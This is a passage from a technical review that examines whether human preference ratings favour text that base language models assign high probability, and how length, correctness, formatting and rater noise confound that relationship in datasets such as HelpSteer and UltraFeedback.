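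For UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted a success only when a model's probabilities ranked all four answers to a prompt in exactly the right order. The base models succeeded 2% to 3% of the time, compared with about 4% for random orders. Ties in GPT-4's marks may explain the low rate, since no strict order can match a tie. These figures are not comparable with the 58% to 60% agreement that Zhang and colleagues found on the same dataset, which is for pairs of answers.

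Results on HH also differ between papers. With per-token scores, Yuan and colleagues got 45% under the first LLaMA, which is close to the result with total scores, while Chen and colleagues got 52% under Llama 2. The two teams may have used different portions of the data or handled long conversations differently. The seven-point difference is about the size of the effect that Zhang and colleagues report.

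### Training on preferences barely moves the rate

Chen and colleagues found that the agreement rate hardly changed after a model was trained on raters' choices. On the HH test pairs, with the per-token average, agreement was 52.1% for Llama 2 as a base model and 52.0% as a chat assistant. Gemma went from 51.9% to 52.5%, and Tülu 2 went from 51.8% before DPO to 51.4% after it.

The reason is that DPO rewards a relative gain over the starting model, and the chosen response can make that gain without ever overtaking the rejected one. Suppose the starting model gives the rejected response a total log-likelihood c nats higher. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model puts the chosen response first only when the loss on that pair (the penalty that training reduces) falls to

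ln(1 + e^(−βc))

or below, where β is the KL coefficient, the strength of the pull toward the starting model. Every pair begins with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, a setting they used, a gap of 10 nats requires the loss to fall to 0.31. A gap of 100 nats requires about 0.00005, which no sensible training run will reach, and the VPN pair had a gap of 458.

One experiment trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH with DPO and tracked the pairs that the model had initially ranked against the raters. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had switched to the raters' preference on fewer than 10% of those pairs. The loss fell mainly because the model grew more confident in its rankings, including many that already agreed with the raters.

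This matters for mode collapse because the starting model's probabilities persist even where raters chose against them. A trained assistant could stay close to conventional text simply because it started there, even if raters had no bias toward such text. The experiment used only small models and a single dataset, and many of the unflipped pairs differ more in length than in conventionality. It also tested responses from the dataset, which may be quite unlike those the trained model writes.

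### Open-ended requests with 25 ratings each

All of these datasets either contain many prompts with a fairly clear right answer or, like TL;DR, cover a single narrow task. Mode collapse is most visible in open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 such requests, with 15 model responses to each, and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses.

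They then compared each response's average human rating with its perplexity under 56 language models, many of which had already been trained as assistants. They report correlations rather than agreement rates, so their results do not fit into the tables above. The correlation fell sharply among responses that people rated about equally, and it also fell among responses that divided the raters. The same was true of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

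This appears to fit the 2020 results, in which likelihood separated a weak model's better and worse summaries but was of little use on a stronger model's. But part of the drop comes from how the responses were selected. To find responses of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low average ratings, and a correlation shrinks when one variable has less room to vary, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. The test of disagreement uses only the 2% to 16% of responses with the most divided ratings, or 15 to 120 of the 750, and a correlation computed from 15 responses is very imprecise.

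The comparison also cannot show whether typicality breaks ties between equally good responses, the role Zhang and colleagues assign to it. The ratings are used to establish that two responses are equally good, and, as with HelpSteer's correctness marks, they would already include any bonus for conventional text. A factual answer can be checked without ratings, but it is hard to say what would replace them for a metaphor about time.

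## Human ratings from very improbable to very probable text

Preference datasets cover a narrow band of probability because the models that write the responses seldom produce gibberish or meaningless repetition. To learn how people judge text outside that band, researchers must collect ratings of texts chosen or generated to span a wide range of likelihood. The two studies that did this most directly used models that are now outdated. In both, ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

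### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human ratings of GPT-2 text vary with its likelihood. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of the HelpSteer regression.) They gave the 774-million-parameter version the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations that covered a wide range of log-likelihood, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Because every continuation had 30 tokens, total and per-token average log-likelihood rank them identically, so length cannot distort the result as it did in the counts on chat data.

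The average rating rose with total log-likelihood up to about −58, or −1.9 nats per token, and then fell. The team named this reversal the likelihood trap. Their examples, from two prompts, include text from both sides of the peak.

| Prompt | Total | Per token | What GPT-2 wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Falcons | −14 | −0.5 | Finished the sentence, then copied the prompt from its first word |
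| Phone menu | −23 | −0.8 | Finished the sentence, then copied the prompt |
| Atlanta Falcons | −74 | −2.5 | A plausible remark about the team, then one about a cornerback |
| Phone menu | −86 | −2.9 | A plausible complaint about the company |
| Phone menu | −229 | −7.6 | A few ordinary words, then strings of letters and names |

Copied text gets a high likelihood because its wording is already in the prompt, as with HelpSteer's summaries. Human readers rate it lower because they learn nothing new from the repetition.

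The published turning point of −58.09 is less precise than it looks. The curve has only 20 points, each the average of five continuations. Raters also disagreed a great deal. In a separate check where five people judged each item, their agreement was about 0.20 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The turning point also depends on the model. A stronger model assigns good prose higher probability, so its turning point would be closer to zero.

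Fewer than 0.5% of the continuations GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling were more probable than the point where human ratings start to fall. A preference dataset built from such samples would contain almost no text beyond that point, so its raters would appear to favour more probable text throughout. A positive weight on likelihood in HelpSteer is therefore compatible with ratings falling for extremely probable text.

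The 0.5% is an overall figure, and for some prompts nearly half of the samples passed the cutoff. After the opening line of a famous prayer, for instance, the right continuation is close to certain, so a text can be very probable without being bad. The turning point must therefore depend on the prompt, and a single number cannot be right for all prompts.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment on ordinary text, with nearly 10,000 continuations and over 38,000 paired ratings. They compared four sampling methods, each at several settings. Settings that made GPT-2's output less varied generally earned better ratings, and sampling directly from the model, the most varied method, came last. The evidence that ratings rise as text becomes more probable is far stronger than the evidence for the exact point where they start to fall. The raters were in effect rewarding a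 model for varying less, which is the worry about mode collapse, but they had good reason to because many of GPT-2's unlikely words were plain mistakes.

The team tested a sampler that avoided the trap by discarding every continuation with a total log-likelihood above −58, and favoured the more probable ones among the rest. It did worse than all the standard methods, which suggests that likelihood itself doesn't please raters. Another comparison partly explains this result. The team paired continuations with the same total log-likelihood, one from a standard method and one sampled directly from the model. Raters clearly preferred those written at a temperature of 0.7, though the result was less clear for the other standard methods.

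Two texts can have the same average surprise even if one consists of fairly likely words and the other has one bizarre word among very predictable ones. A reader would notice the bizarre word, but the per-token average used in the HelpSteer regression doesn't distinguish the two texts.

### The expected information hypothesis

Meister and colleagues tried to explain why the best text is not the most probable text. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the idea. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a surprise of 51 nats, but nobody would expect to see it. Nearly every sequence has about 60 heads and a surprise close to 67 nats, the average for 100 flips of this coin.

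According to the expected information hypothesis, text seems human when its surprise is within some small ε of the model's entropy, H. The surprise of a text is its total log-likelihood with the sign reversed, and H is the average surprise of the texts the model would write. Text with much more surprise is hard to process, and text with much less is dull.

To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Reddit stories and used a version of BART (an early Facebook model) fine-tuned to summarize news. They generated the texts with seven decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each next word. For each method and task, five annotators rated 200 examples from 0 to 7, scoring stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy.

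No one can compute the entropy exactly, because it is a sum over every possible text. Meister and colleagues estimated it for each input by averaging the surprise of 100 samples from the model. They set ε to one standard deviation of the surprise. Giving each input its own entropy avoids the problem with GPT-2's single cutoff of −58.

For each input, the researchers counted how many of four texts, the human-written reference and the three that raters ranked highest, had a surprise within one standard deviation of the entropy. They compared this share with the share for random samples from the model, which would be about 68% if surprise followed a bell curve. These texts fell inside the interval more often than the random samples, and the difference was significant at the 1% level. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. The paper gives the significance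 but not the two shares, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

The human-written references are one reason to doubt that the test shows people prefer moderately surprising text. One of the four texts counted for each input was a reference, and it ranked first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. Pretraining and fine-tuning both push a model to assign human text about the same surprisal as its own samples, so the references would fall near the entropy whatever people liked about them. The best-rated model texts also clustered near the entropy, but less tightly than the references.

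The other reason is that fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the improbable side of the interval, because nearly all the decoding methods favour probable words. The study therefore mostly compares texts of medium probability with texts that are too probable. The ratings support the falling half of the curve but, as Meister and colleagues acknowledge, barely cover the rising half.

### Creative writing by newer models

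No newer study seems to have measured the 2020 curve again with a current model, but several relate surprise to human judgements of creative writing, where mode collapse matters most.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary readers. The study collected 100 stories by people on Reddit and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. In 441 evaluations, 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, such as fluency, surprise and creativity, without knowing who wrote them. The study measured each story's perplexity with Llama 3 8B, a base model.

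Readers slightly preferred predictable stories. Perplexity had a negative rank correlation with almost every quality, most strongly with effectiveness (how well the story achieves its aim) at −0.23 and elaboration at −0.21. If both measures followed bell curves, −0.23 would mean that the more predictable of two random stories would be rated more effective about 58% of the time, which is close to the agreement rates on HelpSteer2.

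The correlation with perplexity comes almost entirely from the human stories and was negligible among the machine-written ones. Reddit stories range from polished to clumsy, and an improbable phrase in an amateur's story is often awkward. This fits the human stories' correlations being strongest for fluency and effectiveness. Current models rarely write clumsy sentences, which may be why the correlation fades, as it did in OpenAI's 2020 summaries when the writer improved.

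The study is also noisy, with about 2.2 ratings per story. In addition, 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in translation, so some may have judged wording that Llama never scored. A rank correlation measures only whether ratings tend to rise or fall as surprise increases. If readers liked medium surprise best, the rise and fall in ratings could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

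*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even weaker relation in its comparison of the perplexity of texts labelled creative and uncreative. Its 150 human-written narratives averaged 7.03 and its 150 machine-written ones 7.36, with a standard deviation of about 4 in each group. Those labels follow authorship, so they reveal little about taste. The study's comparison of research papers is more useful because reviewers decided which were accepted. It covered the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers, grouped by scores for soundness and presentation so that novelty would be the main remaining difference. The accepted ones averaged 8.62 and the rejected ones 8.50. With a gap that small, the accepted paper would be the more surprising one in about 52% of random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, which sampling error alone could produce.

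Professional writers reward surprise more, as long as it makes sense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers judged whether individual expressions made sense alone, fit the context, and were novel, and the researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria. The researchers calculated perplexity from counts of word sequences in the models' training text, not from a neural model, so their measure is related to base-model likelihood but not identical to it.

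For each standard deviation increase in log perplexity, the odds that a writer would find an expression creative nearly doubled (a factor of 1.96). Yet in the most surprising quarter, writers judged the expression not creative about 91% of the time. Unusual wording is nearly necessary for some kinds of creativity, but most unusual wording is not creative. Since "novel" is part of the definition of creativity, the result also reflects whether writers noticed surprise more than whether they liked the text. The same caution applies to *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), in which a word's surprise correlated moderately with how novel people found a metaphor.

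How well surprising expressions fitted their context also depended on who wrote the text. In human passages, they fitted as well as ordinary ones did. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation of extra perplexity lowered the odds of fitting the context by about 38%, and in the older OLMo's by about 16%. Small samples from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed the same trend, but not significantly. A rater who has read a lot of model text could therefore learn, with good reason, to distrust unusual phrasing in it, and this would appear in a regression as a preference for typical text.

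Different audiences also seem to prefer different amounts of surprise. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 models to compute the perplexity of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. Perplexity was below average for bestsellers and for novels rated highly on GoodReads, a reader-review site. It was highest for novels by Nobel laureates and for canonical novels, those in anthologies, classics series and college syllabi. The sign of the correlation therefore changes with whose approval is used to measure quality, though this is not a controlled comparison, because people choose which novels to read and rate. Annotators for preference datasets, who are paid to judge many short texts, probably have tastes closer to those of GoodReads readers than to those of the Nobel committee.

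The best recent evidence on very improbable text comes from studies that vary sampling temperature. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p sampling, people rated creative writing from 1 to 10 at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. A critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), examines a second human study by the same team and notes that quality scores for all samplers were lower at higher temperatures than in other conditions, such as temperature 1. Diversity scores were lower too. This matches the left side of GPT-2's curve, although temperature is only an indirect measure of a text's likelihood.

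All these texts differ in many ways besides predictability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tried to build story pairs that differ only in predictability, but it used models instead of people as judges.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

The HelpSteer regression assumes that each extra nat per token changes ratings by the same amount, however probable the text already is. If ratings actually rise and then fall as text becomes more probable, α measures the slope only over the range of likelihoods in the data.

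Suppose that a response's score depends on its per-token log-likelihood ℓ as follows, with the top of the hill at ℓ* and a constant k that sets its steepness:

score(ℓ) = −(k/2)(ℓ − ℓ*)²

Subtracting the scores of two responses A and B gives

score(A) − score(B) = k(ℓ* − m)(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

where m is the midpoint between ℓ_A and ℓ_B. This has the same form as the HelpSteer formula, with k(ℓ* − m) in place of α. Each pair therefore has its own α, which is positive below the top of the hill, zero at the top and negative beyond it. A regression that fits one α to all pairs returns an average of these slopes, in which pairs with wide gaps count most.

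The next table uses invented values, with the top at −1 nat per token and k = 1. In every row the two responses differ by 0.62 nats per token, the typical gap in HelpSteer pairs matched on correctness.

| Midpoint of the pair | α for that pair | How often the more probable response wins |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 1.2 | 68% |
| −1.6 | 0.6 | 59% |
| −1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | 44% |

Raters with a single fixed taste would produce any of these results, depending on which texts they rated. Many combinations of k and ℓ* give the same slope, so the second row's resemblance to the HelpSteer estimate does not show that HelpSteer's responses lie 0.6 nats below a peak.

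A limited range of texts can also distort results on comprehensibility, which is not the same as likelihood. *Predicting subjective ratings of affect and comprehensibility with text features* found that readers of a nineteenth-century narrative poem liked pages more the better they understood them. Earlier work on short stories had found that readers preferred stories of intermediate difficulty to the easiest and hardest ones. The researchers suggest that no page of the poem was easy enough for liking to decline.

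HelpSteer's figures do not fit the simple hill-shaped curve perfectly. The strange wrong answers in the full sample should lie further down the curve, where it is steeper, yet α was lower in the full sample than among the matched pairs. This is possibly because ratings flatten out at the bottom, since annotators cannot rate a nonsensical answer below 0.

The shape of the curve matters for mode collapse because training moves a model along it. Suppose training makes an assistant's responses more probable. If ratings rise and then fall with likelihood, raters' preference for more probable responses should weaken and eventually disappear, whereas it would persist if the relationship were a straight line. But a reward model trained only on pairs from the rising side has no examples of the decline, so it may keep rewarding likelihood after people would have stopped.

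The sign of the correlation can also depend on whether individual responses or batch averages are compared. Tan and colleagues sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after RLHF, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, and scored them with a reward model rather than human ratings. Among individual responses, those more probable under the original model tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.38). Between batch averages, the correlation was −0.93, and batches sampled at higher temperatures had lower likelihood and higher reward.

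Researchers could look for a curve in existing preference data by grouping pairs by midpoint and fitting a separate α to each group. Since the peak probably differs between prompts, they should measure each midpoint relative to the average surprise of the model's answers to that prompt, as Meister and colleagues did. Ordinary preference data would still contain too few texts near the extremes to locate the peak, so someone would have to generate such texts with a current model and pay people to rate them.

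## Length, correctness and other factors that vary with probability

A response's log-likelihood depends on its length as well as its wording, so raters who like long answers can appear to like probable text, or to dislike it. Accuracy, coherence and layout confound the correlation in a similar way and are harder to measure than length.

### How length changes each measure

Total log-likelihood falls as a response grows, as the "Paris." example showed, while the per-token average usually rises. At the start of a response, the model has only the prompt as context, and many openings are possible. A few words later, the topic, tone and half-finished sentence rule out most continuations.

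Suppose the first ten tokens of any reply cost 4 nats of surprise each and every later token costs 1.

| Reply | Total surprise | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 40 + 10 = 50 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 200 tokens | 40 + 190 = 230 nats | 1.15 nats |

The long reply is 180 nats less probable in total but 1.35 nats per token more predictable, even though the same rule produced both replies. That per-token difference is more than twice the typical gap of 0.62 in HelpSteer's correctness-matched pairs. Length also affects less extreme pairs, since replies of 50 and 100 tokens average 1.6 and 1.3 nats per token, a difference of about half the typical gap.

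In real responses, longer text tends to have lower perplexity, but the relationship is loose. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of several trained models' answers under the Llama 2 13B base model. The model with the shortest answers, averaging 604 characters, had the highest perplexity (8.2), and their own best model averaged 1,193 characters and a perplexity of 2.9. But two other models both averaged about 830 characters and had perplexities of 3.4 and 7.0, so length is only one of several influences.

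Total log-likelihood depends on length even when texts are similar in length. In their 2020 OpenAI study, Stiennon and colleagues aimed for summaries under 48 tokens and, to limit the effect of length, kept only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens. Length still lowered their agreement rates, by an amount that can be estimated from the published figures.

If length were the only link between likelihood and the labelers' choices, their expected rate of agreement would be the chance that both favoured the longer summary plus the chance that both favoured the shorter one. For the 6.7B supervised model's summaries, that is 0.264 × 0.569 + 0.736 × 0.431 ≈ 0.467. The table shows the same calculation for each set of summaries, with the 6.7B scorer.

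| Who wrote both summaries | Longer one had higher log-likelihood | Labeler chose the longer one | Agreement expected from length alone | Agreement observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit posts | 27.6% | 54.4% | 48.0% | 61.9% |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit posts | 26.4% | 56.9% | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B model trained on human feedback | 30.4% | 55.8% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 36.3% | 62.4% | 46.6% | 47.6% |

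Length alone would produce almost exactly the rates below 50%, so those rates are not evidence that labelers disliked probable text. For the supervised models' Reddit summaries, agreement was 14 and 8 points higher than length predicts, which means length obscured part of the labelers' preference for probable text. That preference still shrinks as the model writing the summaries improves. The calculation is crude because it accounts for which summary was longer but not by how much.

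### What leaving out length does to α

Statisticians have a formula for the error that an omitted variable causes. Suppose the log-odds that raters choose response A over B are

α × (difference in log-likelihood) + λ × (difference in log length)

where λ is the raters' liking for longer answers. A researcher who leaves length out of the regression will estimate

α + λδ

in place of α. Here δ is the slope from a regression of the length difference on the log-likelihood difference, or how much longer a response tends to be for each extra nat. The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression, where leaving out any variable that affects the choice also pulls the other coefficients slightly toward zero.

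With per-token log-likelihood, δ is usually positive, so raters' preference for long answers inflates the estimate of α. In an invented example, the log-length differences have an SD of 0.5 (one response is typically about 1.6 times as long as the other) and correlate at 0.3 with the likelihood differences, so δ = 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.62 ≈ 0.24. If λ is 1, a response twice as long as its rival wins two times in three, other things being equal, and raters with a true α of 0.33 would produce the published 0.57. Length could account for all of the 0.57 only if λ were about 2.4, in which case a response twice as long would win 84% of the time.

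With total log-likelihood, δ is negative. Near 100 tokens, one extra token lowers the total by about 1 nat and adds about 1% to the length, so δ is roughly −0.01. The HelpSteer estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.0057 on the total. With λ at 1, the regression would give 0.0057 − 0.01, or about −0.004, so raters who liked both long answers and typical text would seem to dislike probable text. This probably explains much of the reversal in Chen and colleagues' counts, where switching from average to total log-likelihood turned slight positive leans negative.

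Length can also affect tests of whether models give wrong answers lower probability. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) proved that rankings of methods for detecting wrong answers become distorted when the probability score and the measure of correctness share a bias. They found that length had this effect in tests on four datasets and four models.

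### How much raters favour longer answers

The size of λ varies between datasets. The clearest recent estimate comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 30,800 judgements by 227 annotators, excluding ties. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Because the length ratio in these pairs is at least 1.5, λ must be below 2.4. If the longer response was typically 2 to 2.5 times as long, λ was between about 1.1 and 1.4.

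Part of the preference for longer answers must be good judgement, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated length bias together with a model of response quality, their estimate of the bias fell to between 0.69 and 0.81, equivalent to a win rate of 67% to 69% for the longer answer.

Other datasets give a wide range:

- In votes by users of the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, according to Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. (This is a different team from that of the HelpSteer regression.) They found a smaller gap in UltraFeedback, 198 words against 175.
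- *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no gap in the data it examined, with 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones.
- At the other extreme, people who judged the relevance of Hindi responses for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, chose the longer one 85.6% of the time.

A few very long answers can create an average gap in length, so the gap is a poor measure of how often the longer answer wins. People also choose the longer answer for different reasons. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. Such users would add to λ without judging the quality of the text.

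### Ways to remove length

Dividing the total by the number of tokens is one of many possible corrections. A more general version divides the total by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the total unchanged and 1 gives the average. In the example above, the 20-token and 200-token replies tie at a power of about 0.66. The researcher's choice of power therefore determines which reply scores higher, with smaller powers favouring the short reply and larger ones the long reply.

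Linguists have a measure that corrects for rare words too. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts the log-probability each word would have from its frequency alone, then divides by the length:

SLOR = (log-probability of the sentence − sum of the log-frequencies of its words) / number of words

An answer that has to name an obscure drug would be penalized less under the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) than under a plain average of log probability. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses SLOR to control for length, word frequency and context together. Earlier work by Lau and colleagues found that SLOR best predicted how acceptable people find a sentence, but *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that it did poorly with the paper's own models. Neither result concerns preferences between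 chatbot answers.

A safer approach is to include length in the regression and estimate its effect from the data. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 to test whether labelers preferred their model's summaries just for being longer. They fitted a logistic regression on the identity of the writer and the log of the ratio of the two lengths, then set the log ratio to zero to estimate the preference between summaries of equal length. This reduced the advantage of the models trained on human feedback over human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7B model still won about 65% of the time.

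Researchers can also compare only texts of equal length, as in the GPT-2 experiment with 30-token continuations. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which of the two they were more likely to encounter in the world. They tested GPT-2 and eight other models from the same period or earlier. When the researchers altered a natural sentence so that the new version was at least as probable under a given model, people still tended to choose the original. In one pair, GPT-2 assigned "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability 24 nats higher than that of an awkward but readable sentence, and all ten people who saw the pair chose the readable one. Log-likelihood is therefore not a pure measure of typicality even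 when length is matched, at least for models of that age. Newer models should make fewer errors of this kind.

Loosely matching texts on length leaves much of length's effect in place. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limited the length ratio to 2 when it sampled pairs from HelpSteer3, to study biases other than length. The summaries in the OpenAI study varied in length by about the same factor, and length still strongly affected their total log-likelihood.

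### What equal correctness marks leave open

Two answers with the same correctness mark can still differ in accuracy, which inflates α if the more accurate one is usually also the more probable. HelpSteer's published statistics allow a rough estimate of how large this hidden difference must be to explain the preference for more typical answers. Across the dataset, each extra point of correctness goes with 0.84 more points of helpfulness, with a residual SD of 0.51, or 0.72 for the difference between two answers. If A is d points more accurate than B, A should get the higher helpfulness mark with probability Φ(0.84d / 0.72), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The published α implies that an answer one SD more typical than its rival wins 59% of the time. A hidden accuracy advantage of about 0.19 points would produce the same win rate, which would be enough to explain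 the whole effect.

It is less clear whether typical answers have such an advantage. Rounding to whole marks leaves a spread of about 0.41 points in accuracy between answers with the same mark. To reach 0.19, the likelihood differences would have to correlate with these hidden accuracy differences at about 0.46, which is high for a measure as crude as average surprise. Annotator mistakes would widen the hidden differences and lower the correlation needed. Hidden accuracy could therefore easily explain part of α, but it could explain all of it only if it correlated strongly with likelihood.

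Accuracy is only one of the remaining factors. A correct answer can still be muddled or in the wrong format. It can also ignore an instruction about tone, which an annotator might mark down for helpfulness but not for correctness. A base model's probabilities reflect several of these faults. For example, if the prompt asks for three bullet points, a response written in paragraphs will contain tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

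The evidence is strongest for coherence. Wang and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 13B could tell real documents from copies with their sentences shuffled before they adopted perplexity as their measure of coherence. It succeeded on 99.7% of legal texts and 98.5% of Reddit texts. Perplexity must therefore capture some of what raters mean by clarity, although responses to the same prompt seldom differ as much as a document and its shuffled copy.

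The matched-pair α therefore combines the raters' preference for typical text with their preference for every unmeasured quality that correlates with typicality. By the omitted-variable formula, each such quality adds the product of its λ and δ to α.

More votes of the same kind would not separate true quality from a preference for likely text. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any attribute that a whole pool of annotators favours. The same argument applies to the HelpSteer equation, where the reward is r_true + α × log-likelihood. Adding c × log-likelihood to r_true and subtracting c from α leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so only information from outside the votes can determine c. Correctness marks are such information, but they come from the same annotators.

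### Smaller threats

One model wrote all the HelpSteer responses, while the Arena data mixes answers from more than 70 models. Some of the preference for more probable text in the Arena data may arise because better models write more predictably. Including each model's identity in the regression, as Stiennon and colleagues did, would remove that part. HelpSteer avoids this problem, but its α may not hold for other models' answers.

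Nvidia published HelpSteer before Llama 3.1 and GLM-4.5 came out, so its responses may be in the two base models' pretraining data. A memorised response gets a high likelihood however odd it is. Because all of a prompt's responses appear in the same public file, this would bias α only if the preferred ones were easier to memorise. The risk of bias is greater for Reddit votes, since people copy popular comments more often.

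A base model's training data can also overlap with preference data in style, even if it contains none of the same responses. Since late 2022, a lot of text from assistants trained on human preferences has appeared on the web, and a base model trained on that text will give its style high probability. Part of the correlation between likelihood and preference might then reflect what raters rewarded in earlier assistants. Researchers could test this by scoring the same pairs under a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT. The older base models in the counts by Chen and colleagues showed weaker leans, but they were also smaller.

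**Formatting.** On MultiPref, responses with Markdown formatting won at log-odds of 0.98, almost the same as long responses. *From Lists to Emojis* found that people favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but that only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The later markers in a numbered list are nearly certain, so they raise a response's average token likelihood, whereas an emoji may lower it.

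Formatting also correlates with length, so correcting for one can change the other. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a small model with a published length-penalty method at its recommended strength, its answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose from 58% to 70%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding a length penalty to reinforcement learning shortened the model's answers but made it express more confidence and do worse on open factual questions. In a regression, too, when several features vary together, the coefficient on one depends on which others the researcher includes, and the fit does not show which feature the raters cared about.

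Human ratings are noisy because people do not always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, and they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That is the rate expected if each judgement independently matches a person's settled preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). With that much noise, 57% agreement between likelihood and single judgements would correspond to about 62% agreement with settled preferences. Such noise makes the preference for likelier text look smaller than it is, provided the errors are unrelated to likelihood. They would be related if, for example, hurried raters fell back on the more familiar wording. Noise in the correctness marks weakens the control for correctness, so α includes more hidden quality.

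Average surprise per token is almost useless for comparing very long responses. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) examines reasoning traces of about 25,000 tokens. Most tokens in a trace are highly predictable, so the averages for different answers to the same prompt were nearly identical. Using the mean surprise of the 100 least expected tokens instead made the differences between answers 10 to 15 times larger. HelpSteer's responses average only about 500 characters. An α in nats per token estimated from such short texts cannot be applied to long reports or reasoning traces, where answers hardly differ on that scale.

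Zhang and colleagues presumably allowed for shared responses by grouping pairs by prompt, but this doesn't account for the dependence between pairs marked by the same person. About 200 annotators produced 37,120 rated responses, or roughly 190 each, and each annotator's taste affects all of their ratings. This does not bias α, but it could make the standard error too small. Researchers could check for this in MultiPref, one of the few public datasets that identify the annotator.

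### A fuller regression on HelpSteer

HelpSteer's public ratings would allow a direct test of several of these explanations. For pairs with equal correctness marks, the log-odds that A gets the higher helpfulness mark would be

αΔℓ + λΔlog n + κ₁Δcoherence + κ₂Δcomplexity + κ₃Δverbosity

where Δ is the value for A minus the value for B, ℓ is the per-token log-likelihood and n is the number of tokens. A researcher should add the terms in stages. The fit with likelihood alone should reproduce the published 0.57, which would also settle how Zhang and colleagues handled ties. Log length should come next, and the three marks last. The scoring should put the prompt and a label such as "Answer:" in front of each response, so that short answers do not look improbable for the wrong reason.

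| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| α stays near 0.57 throughout | Neither length nor the extra marks explain the lean. Hidden accuracy and formatting remain possible. |
| α falls when log length enters | Part of the lean was a liking for longer answers. |
| α rises when log length enters | Length was hiding part of the lean, for instance because annotators preferred shorter answers. |
| α falls only when coherence enters | Typical answers were clearer, or annotators found familiar wording clearer. |
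| α falls to about zero | HelpSteer gives no evidence of a taste for typical text beyond what the annotators marked. |

The fourth result would be the hardest to interpret. If annotators give smooth, familiar prose higher coherence scores because it is familiar, those scores contain some of the bias, and controlling for them would remove part of the effect the regression is supposed to measure. The estimate would then be too high without the coherence control and too low with it.

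Wang and colleagues published a regression of helpfulness on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last three together explained only about 1% of the variance that correctness left unexplained, which is too little for them to absorb much of another variable's effect. If the same holds among matched pairs, adding these three marks would lower α by no more than about a tenth.

This also makes a large length effect less likely in HelpSteer than in MultiPref, since the verbosity score nearly measures length. But the published regression pools all prompts, and much of the variation in verbosity is probably between tasks. A one-word classification and a long essay can both be fully helpful. Annotators might care more about length within a single prompt, so log length is the term most worth adding.

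The sample is large enough for the test. The published standard error is 0.073, and controlling for log length would increase it only slightly unless length and likelihood were very closely related. If α fell to 0.3, it would still be about four standard errors from zero. The test also needs little computation. The prompts and responses come to about 28 million tokens, at four characters per token, and a base model has to process them only once.

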